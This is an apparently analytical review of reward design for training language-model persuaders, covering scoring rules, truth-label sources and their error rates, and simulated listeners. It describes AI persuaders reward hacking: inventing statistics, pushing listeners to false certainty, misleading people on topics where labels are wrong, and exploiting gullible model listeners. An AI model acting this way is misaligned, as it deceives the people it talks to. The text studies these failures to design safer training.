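*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest existing reward to a logarithmic, truth-conditioned one. The researchers trained teams of two to four copies of a model to pick the best of four options. Each option had five ratings, and each team member saw only some of them, so the members had to share what they knew. After every message, a program calculated the probability of the correct option given the ratings each listener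 had seen or heard. The speaker earned the gain in log probability, summed across listeners. If a message raised the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, the speaker earned one bit for each, before some adjustments.

On its own, this reward would have given credit for fabrication, because a speaker could invent a rating that happened to point toward the correct option. Chen and colleagues therefore gave positive credit only for correct ratings that the speaker had seen or heard from a teammate. A correct guess earned no credit, and fabrication carried an extra penalty.

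Clipping some rewards at zero also protected honest speakers from a penalty. The best option might have one poor rating, and a speaker who reported it first would temporarily lead the listeners away from the right answer. Clipping didn't encourage bluffing, because unsupported statements could never earn a positive reward, but it did mean that speakers received almost no penalty for true but misleading statements.

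The trained models did better than their starting versions on all seven collaboration tasks they hadn't seen in training. They also beat models trained only on the team's final result, by an average of 3 to 3.6 points per task. Some of that advantage may come from other rewards in the scheme, including one for adding up the ratings correctly. For the reward, the audience was a calculation that took every reported rating at face value, so flattery or a confident tone couldn't influence it. The experiment therefore avoids most of what makes persuasion hard to reward safely.

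### Whether the persuader sees the label

If the persuader sees the label, its q is effectively 1 or 0. The signed shift, the clipped shift and both proper rules then all give the highest reward when the listener ends up certain of the truth. The persuader doesn't have to guess which side is right, so it has no reason to bluff and spends no conversations arguing for the wrong side.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) uses this arrangement for teaching. A teacher model receives a question together with its solution and writes an explanation. Part of its reward is the log probability that a student model gives to the solution after reading the explanation. The teacher could raise this probability by simply repeating the solution, without showing the student how to reach it, so a second part of the reward penalises steps to which the student assigns low probability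 given only the question and the explanation so far.

A persuader that sees the label can take a similar shortcut by announcing that experts have checked the claim and found it true. If the listener trusts the announcement, the persuader can succeed without giving an argument, so it gets no practice at arguing.

Showing the persuader the label also creates a problem after training. The persuader has learned to argue for whatever its instructions mark as true, without needing to check. Once people are using the model, nobody supplies reliable labels. If a user marks a false claim as true, the persuader may argue for it as well as it would for a true one, so training might add little or nothing to its persuasive asymmetry.

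If the label is hidden from the persuader, its errors of judgement lower its reward, and the Brier rule determines by how much. Suppose a fraction r of the claims to which the persuader gives probability q are true. If it brings every listener from p₀ to q, its average reward is (r − p₀)² − (r − q)². For example, if listeners start at 0.5 and the persuader is 90% confident in claims of which only 60% are true, it loses 0.08 per conversation on average, whereas saying nothing would earn it 0. A persuader that correctly gave those claims 60% would gain 0.01.

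This gives the persuader a reason to check its facts before arguing. Hanson similarly points out that scoring rules give human forecasters an incentive to gather information they wouldn't otherwise have. A language model might work through a calculation or run a search before taking a side.

Hiding the label slows learning, though, because a low reward can result from arguing badly for the right side or arguing well for the wrong one. If the training claims are too hard for the persuader to judge, a proper rule will mainly teach it to leave listeners' beliefs unchanged. If 80% of the claims are true, a persuader trained on the signed shift can do well by arguing for every claim without examining any of them. A balanced set of true and false claims removes that shortcut.

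The designers must also decide whether the persuader picks its own side. If it does, it will mostly argue for what it judges to be true, so it may get little practice in handling requests to promote falsehoods. If sides are instead assigned at random and the reward still depends on the label, a persuader told to defend a false claim would get the most reward by ignoring the instruction and moving the listener toward the truth. That would train the kind of refusal that GPT-4o sometimes showed in the conspiracy experiments. It would also make the model unsuitable for legitimate uses such as debate practice, unless it could recognise them.

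### Rewards that use only the label or only the audience

Developers have already tested parts of these formulas separately. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small persuaders with an audience but no truth labels. The persuader had to defend an assigned side of a controversial topic from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and another language model reported how much it agreed. The reward for each turn was the change in agreement as a share of the greatest change possible in that direction:

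- for a rise in agreement, (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)
- for a fall in agreement, (p₁ − p₀)/p₀

Here p is agreement with the persuader's side, on a scale from 0 to 1. A move from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.5 because it covers half of the remaining distance to 1, and a move from 0.9 to 0.95 earns the same for the same reason. Han and colleagues chose this design because they expected it to be harder to win further agreement from someone who already mostly agrees.

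This training raised the average shift in agreement from 11.8 to 14.6 points out of 100 for a persuader built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The shift rose to 17.5 points when the persuader also received predictions of the listener's objections and attitudes, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o. Its instructions prohibited unverified information, but the reward did not depend on whether it complied, because the additional rewards covered only formatting, repetition and length.

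Adding a truth label to this formula wouldn't by itself make the persuader express doubt. If the reward were positive for movement toward the truth and negative for movement away from it, the expected reward for raising a listener's belief from p₀ to p₁ would be (2q − 1)(p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀). This is still linear in p₁, so the persuader would still do best by pushing listeners to certainty in whichever side is more likely to be true.

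Han and colleagues also trained each turn separately, rewarding it only for the change in belief that immediately followed. If they had added the normalised rewards together, a persuader could have increased its total reward by moving the listener back and forth, because a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.50 and a fall back to 0.4 loses only 0.43. But separate training also means that an opening question earns nothing for the better argument it makes possible later.

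Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did the reverse, using labels but no audience. Their model answered factual questions and earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting that it didn't know, and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a simpler reward that gave −1 for anything except a correct answer. (LACIE, a training method that ranks outcomes by whether an answer was correct and whether a listener accepted it, uses both ingredients.)

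Under the simpler reward, admitting ignorance was no better than being wrong, which encouraged the model to guess. With that reward, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that could consult retrieved documents answered 60.3% of the questions on one test correctly and 39.5% wrongly, and almost never said it didn't know. With the three-way reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and only about half as many wrongly (19.4%), and declined to answer the remaining 24.0%.

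The clipped shift also treats silence and error alike, though it gives both zero. The experiment had no listener, so it isn't direct evidence about persuasion, but it shows how quickly a model can stop admitting ignorance when doing so scores no better than a wrong guess.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for declining to answer. In theory, a reward of 0 makes answering worthwhile when the model's best answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 0.5 for declining lowers that threshold to 25%, and a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 75%. As expected, the model declined fewer questions with the penalty than with the bonus (15.4% versus 33.7%) and got more wrong (26.9% versus 15.8%).

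A zero reward for silence wouldn't restrain a persuader in the same way. An open question may have no answer that is more than 50% likely, but either a claim or its denial is always at least 50% likely. Under the signed shift, a persuader can therefore nearly always expect to gain by arguing for the likelier side. The designers could penalize movement away from the truth more than they reward movement toward it. If the penalty were three times the reward, the persuader would do best to argue for claims it considered more than 75% likely, argue against those below 25%, and stay quiet about the rest. When it did argue, it would still do best to push listeners all the way to certainty, whereas under a proper scoring rule it would do best to stop at its own credence.

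## Where the truth labels come from and what their errors do

The reward formulas all take the truth label as given, but designers would have to collect labels for thousands of claims, and some would be wrong. The labels could come from answer keys, machine-checked proofs, forecasts that have since resolved, professional fact-checks, or language models that search the web. A modest number of wrong labels does little harm if the errors are random, but it can do a lot of harm if they are mostly about one subject.

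### Answer keys and proofs

Exams and quizzes are the easiest source of truth labels because they already come with answers. A multiple-choice question is easy to turn into several claims, one true and the others false.

Answer keys contain mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, rechecked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. Of the 73 answers in the keys, two were wrong, both in a 25-question high-school exam, so the error rate was about 3% overall and 8% in that exam. The true rates could be higher, because this check misses an error in the key when more than one model gives the same wrong answer.

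Answer keys for very hard questions are less reliable. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 expert-written questions, and confirmed only 668 of them as correct in the first round. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors. The original key evidently marked many right answers as wrong, so a persuader trained on it would have lost reward for convincing people of those answers.

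Machine-checked mathematics is the most accurate source of truth labels. Someone writes a claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true. The main remaining risk is that this statement may not mean quite the same thing as the English sentence the persuader will argue about. Checking a proof takes little computation. Writing one can take a lot of work, though language models can now do much of it. Labeling a claim false requires a proof that it is false, because failing to prove a claim doesn't refute it. The method covers very little beyond mathematics and some properties of software.

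### Resolved forecasts

A forecasting question gets its label from later events. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the whole process. Agents read news articles and company forecasts, wrote 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025, and kept 1,499 after removing weak, ambiguous and duplicate ones. In January 2026, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up what had happened. When they disagreed, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also answered.

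An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were reversed, and the agents should have discarded the other two questions because the data needed to settle them was unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at about 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%.

People took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, they would need about 390 hours to label 1,800 claims, the number of scenarios Liu and colleagues used to train their persuader. Agents remove most of that labour, but designers still have to wait for the event to happen and for the result to appear in a public record.

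### Professional fact-checks

A small number of professional fact-checkers examine the political and medical claims that people argue about. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations. About three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide and found that more than 30 had stopped publishing in 2025, while only 10 had started. Developers can reuse tens of thousands of existing verdicts, but they can't cheaply commission new ones.

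Researchers have no set of known correct verdicts to check fact-checkers against, so they measure how often fact-checkers agree with each other. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American organisations, had rated. The ratings were identical for 70% of them. Most of the differences came from the rating scales, the emphasis or the exact wording of the claim, and only one pair of verdicts contradicted each other.

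Agreement between fact-checkers can be much lower. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a study in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 social media posts and agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues looked only at claims that two organisations had each chosen to write about, which were probably clearer than the average post. They also set aside differences in scale and emphasis, which a training program can't do when it needs a single label.

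Converting the verdicts creates further errors. *VeriTaS* (2026), a collection of 36,000 fact-checked claims, had to standardise ratings such as "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios". The reward formulas need a label of 0 or 1. Entering "half true" as 0.5 would reward the persuader for leaving people unsure whether the claim is true, when they should be confident that part of it is right and part is wrong. Splitting the claim into parts or leaving it out would be better.

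### Language models as fact-checkers

Only automated checkers can label new claims in very large numbers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On the claims that professional fact-checkers also rated, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84. This correlation is strong, but it isn't an error rate, and designers would still have to decide how high a rating must be to count as "true".

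DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. They measured accuracy with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of PolitiFact's six ratings equal weight. Standard models without web search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help the Gemini models, which rarely cited sources.

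Even GPT-4o's improvement overstates how well it could label new claims. In 46% of its answers, it linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim, so it had often found the published verdict. Newer models are probably better at research, but the relevant test is their accuracy on claims that no fact-checker has covered.

A labeller can match professional fact-checkers and still produce many labels that another professional would dispute. In the study that Wack and Warren cite, the chatbot Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

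The labeller and the persuader may also make the same mistakes. If both learned a popular falsehood from similar training text, the labeller will mark it true, and the persuader will earn full reward for spreading it. Forethought describes a similar problem with using AI systems to judge other AI systems, where small errors in one system could grow in the next.

Simple agreement between two models can't reveal this, because two accurate models agree often without sharing any errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instead uses a measure called error consistency:

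κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of claims on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracy alone. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of claims and both are wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 0.82. If c_obs is 0.96, κ is 0.78, and both models are wrong on 8% of claims instead of 1%. Designers could calculate κ for the persuader and its labeller, using a sample of claims that people have checked carefully.

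### Errors that fall at random

Suppose each label has the same probability e of being wrong, whatever the claim. A persuader that moves the audience by d toward the truth earns d under the signed shift when the label is right and −d when it is wrong. On average it earns

(1 − e)d − ed = (1 − 2e)d

With e = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.24 instead of 0.30. It stays positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the persuader still gains by moving people toward the truth.

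Wrong labels mainly slow learning. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the average reward shrinks by a fifth, but individual rewards vary as much as before. Training then needs roughly 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many labelled claims to get an equally clear signal. If 30% are wrong, it needs about six times as many. Holding more conversations about the same claims doesn't help much, because each conversation about a mislabelled claim repeats the same error.

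Under a proper scoring rule, random errors also make the persuader more cautious. If it is certain that a claim is true, its expected logarithmic score is

(1 − e) ln p₁ + e ln(1 − p₁)

The persuader's expected reward is highest when p₁, the audience's final credence, is 1 − e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, the persuader does best by leaving the audience at 0.9. More generally, a persuader with credence q should aim for e + (1 − 2e)q, so with a credence of 0.8 it should aim for 0.74. The Brier rule gives the same targets. This slight understatement is fairly harmless, and it is better than the effect of the signed shift, which still rewards pushing the audience to certainty.

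If designers know e, they can correct for it. Let R be the reward under the recorded label and R′ the reward under the opposite label. They can replace R with

[(1 − e)R − eR′] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this corrected reward equals the one the persuader would get if every label were right, so the correction removes the excess caution. It doesn't make learning faster, because the individual rewards vary more.

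All of this assumes the persuader can't see the label. If it can, and e is 0.1, one claim in ten trains it to argue for the wrong side, even though it may be able to identify the right one.

### Errors that fall on one topic

The same number of errors has a very different effect if the persuader can recognise where they are. Suppose one topic makes up an eighth of the claims and 80% of its labels are wrong, while all other labels are right. The overall error rate is still 10%, but within that topic 1 − 2e is −0.6. Moving someone 0.3 toward the truth on that topic therefore earns an average reward of −0.18, and moving them 0.3 toward the falsehood earns an average of 0.18.

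| What the persuader does | Average reward if errors are random | Average reward if errors are on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Always argues for the truth | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Argues for falsehoods on that topic only | 0.180 | 0.285 |

When label errors are random, training favours always arguing for the truth because that earns the most reward, but when the errors cluster on one subject, a persuader earns more by misleading people about that subject and being honest about the rest. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. Under such a rule, a persuader that correctly identifies a claim on that subject as true would still do best by leaving the audience's credence at 0.2.

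Real labels have such errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined nine widely used question sets and found that many answer keys treated percentage growth or depreciation as a constant amount. For example, a $20,000 car that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $16,200 after two years, but such a key would give $16,000. A persuader trained on these keys could learn to teach people the wrong method for these problems while explaining everything else correctly.

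Automated labelling tends to produce clusters of errors too, because a model makes the same mistake whenever the same difficulty comes up. One question in the set built by Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Answering it required a database search, which the agents couldn't do reliably. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated the lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. If that happens often, a persuader could learn to argue that obscure official actions never took place. Adding copies of the agent helps only a little. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed copy on 100 or more.

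*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that language models misjudged claims presented as facts significantly more often than claims expressed as opinions, and a persuader can easily tell the two kinds of claim apart.

Some errors come from the labelling rules. In Wilde, Fisher and colleagues' *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news answers, raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark everything else true, including ambiguous claims. That may be a fair way to grade news answers, but training on such labels would reward a persuader for arguing in favour of any claim that nobody can refute.

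A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that a set of labels is safe to train on. The human check by Bosse and colleagues covered 100 of 1,499 questions. Only 29 of the 1,499 were about the COP30 climate negotiations, so a random sample of 100 would include about two of them. Designers would need to check a reasonable number of labels in every topic and look especially closely at claims where a capable model confidently disagrees with the label. *HLE-Verified* found that model confidence was strongly associated with faulty questions and answers.

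### Sets with too many true or false claims

Even if every label is correct, a persuader can do well on an unbalanced set without judging any claims. If 90% of the claims are true and all shifts are equally large, always arguing for the claim earns 80% (0.9 − 0.1) of what a perfect persuader would earn under the signed shift.

A proper scoring rule reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If the audience always starts at 0.5, a persuader that leaves everyone at 0.9, whatever the claim, improves the Brier score by 0.16 on average. A perfect persuader would improve it by 0.25, so the shortcut still achieves 64% of the maximum.

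Collections of fact-checks lean the other way, because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look suspicious. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim true or mostly true. If designers counted all the remaining PolitiFact verdicts as false, always arguing against the claim would earn 78% of the perfect signed score. The forecasting questions are less lopsided. About 29% resolved as "yes", so always arguing for "no" would earn about 42%.

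A persuader trained to debunk everything would mislead the public about half the time, because people seem to doubt true claims about as often as false ones. Wack and Warren studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. In a sample, a second model agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts.

Designers can balance a set by discarding claims from the larger group until true and false are equally common within each topic, although this can remove most of the set. Balancing 10,000 claims that are 90% true would leave only 2,000. Negating a random half of the claims would also make half of the labels true, but it works less well because the persuader can argue for the ordinary claims and against the negated ones and earn the same 80% as before.

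### Conclusions and premises

A truth label covers only the conclusion, so a persuader would still earn full reward for using the false claim that water is lighter than air to convince someone that sound travels faster through water.

Labelling only the premises would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, an earlier version of their conspiracy study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported that when GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, its individual claims averaged 91 out of 100 for accuracy when it argued against conspiracy theories and 90 when it argued for them. Those ratings would give a training program almost no way to tell which side was right.

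Labeling premises as well as conclusions is a much bigger task. Designers can label a conclusion once and reuse the label in every conversation about that claim, but the persuader produces new premises each time. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. At that rate, Liu and colleagues' 14,400 training conversations would contain about 317,000 premises. Only an automated checker could label that many, and training may then teach the persuader to use false premises that the checker misses.

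### Claims that the labels don't reach

Reliable labels are scarcest for the questions people most need help with, where the evidence is scattered or experts disagree. Efforts to improve the labels can make this worse. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a set of short factual questions, removed 145 of its 1,218 remaining questions in a step that dealt with conflicting sources. Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if their agents were very certain that another agent could resolve it. Both choices make the labels more accurate by removing claims that are hard to settle. Professional fact-checkers are also covering less. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, the share of organisations that checked climate claims fell from 75% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 60% to 40%.

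Resolved forecasts are the most promising source of truth labels for harder questions. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggested using AI to write and resolve forecasting questions in large numbers, as Bosse and colleagues later did. About 58% of their questions concerned regulation, US government policy, the economy or international security. Nobody could look up the answers when the AI agents wrote the questions, but the evidence available then still helped predict them. Forecasts by Gemini 3 Pro had an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.21 for giving every question the same 29% chance of "yes". A persuader that could convey this kind of judgement would often make people's beliefs more accurate.

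But forecasting questions can cover contested topics more easily than the specific claims people dispute. For example, one question was whether the US would report at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. Two people could agree on the answer and still disagree about vaccination policy, because their dispute is about what a different policy would do. Bosse and colleagues left questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" to future work. Even those questions would settle only part of the dispute. If the policy is never enacted, the question gets no label. If it is enacted, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened without it.

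The questions also had to resolve within about three months. Forethought points out that very long-run forecasts have well-defined answers that are hard to obtain, so questions about a decision's long-term effects can't be labeled this way.

Chance also makes forecasting labels less informative, even when they are correct. Suppose a kind of event happens 70% of the time. A persuader that leaves audiences at 0.7 gives them better beliefs than one that leaves them at 0.6, but its advantage under the Brier rule averages only 0.01 per question. On any one question, the gap between their scores typically differs from that average by about 0.09. The advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Forecasting questions are often not independent. The set included 121 about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single unexpected agreement could have decided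 many of them.

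## Measuring the audience's belief during training

Designers can reuse a truth label, but they have to measure the audience's belief in every conversation. Every training experiment described so far that included an audience used a language model or a program as the audience. What a persuader learns from such an audience depends on how the designers measure its belief and how closely its belief changes resemble a person's.

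### How many conversations training needs

Liu and colleagues generated 1,800 scenarios, but their final training set held 1,468. The full run was therefore 182 updates of 64 conversations each, or 11,648 conversations rather than 14,400. With up to six turns per conversation and three questions per turn, the run could need about 210,000 belief readings.

Human studies are smaller. Costello and colleagues recruited 3,996 people across four experiments, and Moore analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person. Most of Moore's conversations were limited to ten minutes, and 11,648 conversations of that length would take about 1,900 hours of people's time.

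That doesn't quite rule out a human audience. Liu and colleagues got their best persuader after only 60 updates, or 3,840 conversations, roughly the number of people Costello and colleagues recruited. But they also trained several comparison versions with different rewards, each of which needed its own conversations. A human study would also have to recruit in small batches, because the persuader changes after every 64 conversations and the next volunteers must talk to the new version.

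### Ways to read a belief

Researchers usually measure a person's belief with a slider. Moore asked people to rate how much they agreed with a proposition, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. They answered before the conversation, after each of the persuader's messages, and at the end.

A slider records only what people are willing to report. Someone may move it out of politeness, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see, which psychologists call a demand effect. Asking the same question repeatedly can also change the answers, for instance by encouraging people to stay consistent. Moore had a control group rate one proposition while discussing an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats, and found that ratings moved significantly more when people discussed the proposition they were rating. This comparison accounts for ratings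 that drift on their own, but not for demand effects, because a conversation about dogs gives people no hint of which way they are supposed to move the slider.

A rating at the end of a conversation also can't show whether the new belief will last. In Moore's experiment, about half of the people barely moved. The rest moved further early on, then drifted partway back, finishing about 44 points closer to the persuader's side. Earlier research that Moore cites found that the effects of talking to a chatbot can last for weeks. But a training program needs its reward within minutes, so it can't favour an argument that people still accept a month later over one whose effect fades by the next morning.

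A language model can also state its belief as a number, as the juror did in the courtroom games of Wei and colleagues. This is inexpensive, but the number comes from a model playing a character, and developers train most models to be agreeable. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on tasks in which an AI agent has to deal with a user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. The tasks didn't involve persuasion, but models playing listeners may also be easier to convince than real people.

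Liu and colleagues avoided stated numbers by using their frozen listener's probabilities for "yes" and "no". For each question, the reading was

s = p(yes) − p(no)

which runs from −1 to 1. For a factual claim, designers could ask "Is this claim true?" and use p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) as the credence.

Such a reading can in principle pick up a small change that a stated answer would miss, but 83% of the readings were above 0.95 or below −0.95, so the listener's belief was usually near one extreme or the other. The readings in between were the least reliable. When Liu and colleagues recomputed 309 readings by a more exact method, the two sets matched closely where the listener was decided, but differed by 0.3 on average in the tenth of cases where it was undecided.

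A listener like this would cancel much of the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the persuader's credence is 0.6 and the listener can only be at 0.02 or 0.98. The persuader can't move the listener to 0.6, but flipping it from 0.02 to 0.98 has an expected Brier reward of 0.58² − 0.38², or about 0.19. The persuader therefore maximizes its expected reward by making the listener more certain than it is itself. Averaging over many listeners with different starting views would give a more graded measure, unless they all flip together. That is a real possibility because simulated populations may vary less than human ones, as *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) notes.

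### Training against one fixed listener

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training environment on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics. In it, a sender chooses what information to reveal by publicly committing in advance to how its messages will depend on the facts. A receiver then updates its belief by Bayes' rule and acts. Because the receiver can allow for the sender's motives, its average belief after the messages equals its belief before them. The sender can still gain, for example by moving the belief just past the point where the receiver would act.

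The experiment kept the sender and receiver roles but dropped the commitment. The sender was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that always argued for its assigned claim. The receiver was a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters that rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The sender's reward was the increase in the receiver's support from its initial rating. The claims came from collections of human debates, and many were matters of opinion, so they had no truth labels.

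Cheng and You trained the sender with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and then tested it on two receivers it had never met. These are the average gains after three rounds of conversation, in points on the seven-point scale:

| Receiver | Untrained sender | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
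| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The improvement carried over to both new receivers, so at least some of what the sender learned was not specific to one model. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. The untrained sender moved Mistral's belief more than six times as far as Llama's, while training added only 0.17 points with Llama as the receiver. A gain on this scale therefore means little unless the receiver is known.

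The receiver's instructions described it as a rational agent that was not easily manipulated. They also included the claim that the sender "still uses the information objectively", which would lead an obedient receiver to accept an invented statistic. In one transcript, the receiver asked for data on how courts punish violence compared with other kinds of harm. The sender, here the larger model DeepSeek-R1, replied with a string of percentages and names of institutions. The receiver could not check any of them, and it went from "somewhat inclined to agree" to "inclined to agree".

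Cheng and You asked 45 people to assess the receiver's updates in 149 conversations with DeepSeek-R1. The raters judged the direction of the update reasonable 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third. They rated the reasonableness of the updates' size at about 5 out of 7. This is some evidence that the receiver's updates weren't absurd. But the raters didn't report how the same messages changed their own beliefs, and people can find an update reasonable without being likely to make it themselves. The check also didn't cover conversations with the trained sender, whose messages would be the most likely to produce strange updates.

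### A reward for every turn

Liu and colleagues' method, PROBE-RPO, averages the listener's three yes-or-no readings after each turn and rewards the persuader with half the change in that average. In one test conversation, the persuader played a laboratory manager who wanted a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. After two turns, the average reading was −0.98. The manager then proposed a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and the average rose to 0.45. The reward for that turn was about 0.72, most of the conversation's total reward from the readings.

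The persuader also received a reward for the outcome: 3 for full agreement, 1 for conditional agreement, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. This reward was adjusted according to another model's rating of the persuader's strategy. The turn-by-turn rewards counted at half weight.

Much of the benefit came from groups in which all four conversations received the same outcome reward, so the persuader could learn nothing from that reward. This happened in 21% of groups without the turn-by-turn rewards and 10% with them, and in most of that 10% the readings still separated the conversations. The persuader trained with both rewards left 17.5% of test conversations undecided, compared with 39.2% for the best version trained on outcomes alone. Rejections rose from 4.2% to 9.2%, so the main effect was that more conversations ended in a decision.

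A persuader trained only on the belief readings won full agreement in 19.2% of test scenarios, compared with 52.5% for the combined method. Liu and colleagues found that spelling out who would do what, and by when, was the move most strongly associated with agreement, but it was also associated with the worst readings. Open questions about the listener's concerns were associated with the best readings but had no clear association with agreement.

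In that experiment, designers could check the readings against the listener's final decision. Conversations about factual claims usually don't end in a decision, but designers could create a similar check by asking the listener to use the claim, for example to predict whether a swimmer or someone on the shore would hear a distant bang first.

### How simulated listeners differ from people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models using an online forum where the original posters state whether a reply changed their view. The strongest cues were the same for both, but new content and assertive language swayed people more, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and had certain kinds of surface formatting. Models also gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals than people did. Every model became harder to persuade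 when prompted to observe the exchange instead of playing the person in it.

Moore's human data on credibility are consistent with this. Messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller belief shifts, both in 32 of the new conversations and in an earlier set of 750. The association is weak and may not be causal. Still, a persuader trained on language models could easily learn to rely on authority, which seems to work less well on people.

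Moore also built a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated one sentence stating that the proposition was true, or that it was false. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, it moved an ordinary language-model listener's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. Across 27 propositions, the one-sentence persuader ranked second out of six against this listener, ahead of four leading models. Training with that listener would therefore do little to teach a model to argue.

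The model that plays a listener can matter as much as the character it plays. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on listeners whose written profiles tied the disputed position to their identity. It won full agreement from 65% of these listeners when they were played by Qwen3-14B, the model used in training, 80% when played by GPT-5.6 Luna, and 30% when played by Claude Haiku 4.5. The persuader still beat every untrained persuader overall with all three listener models, so its skill transferred between models, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it on people.

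The evidence that a better simulated user helps with real people comes from outside persuasion. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), people compared two assistants trained with different simulated users. They preferred the one trained with a purpose-trained user model about 57% of the time. The advantage is modest, but it suggests that a limited number of human conversations may be better used to improve and check the simulated audience than to train the persuader directly.

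### Making listeners update as people do

Moore's simulated listener keeps its beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities where a change in one belief affects the others. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each message into points and scores how relevant each point is to each belief, whether it supports or opposes that belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A formula then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that reflects them.

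The one-sentence persuader moved this listener less than GPT-5 did, and came last of the six. Another language model rated how human the listeners seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the network listener 81, real people 80 and the ordinary listener 65. When Moore tried to predict the final beliefs of particular people, the network listener was only slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145 for the ordinary listener. That test used a single proposition and 76 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

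The network listener would be hard to use in training. Moore built networks for only 27 propositions, while Liu and colleagues trained on 1,468 scenarios. The listener's update also depends on a point's relevance and style but not on whether it is true, so an invented study could move the listener as far as a real one.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instead took equations for belief change from psychology and economics and trained language models to follow them. One of these, Grether's model, can be written for a single claim as

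new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

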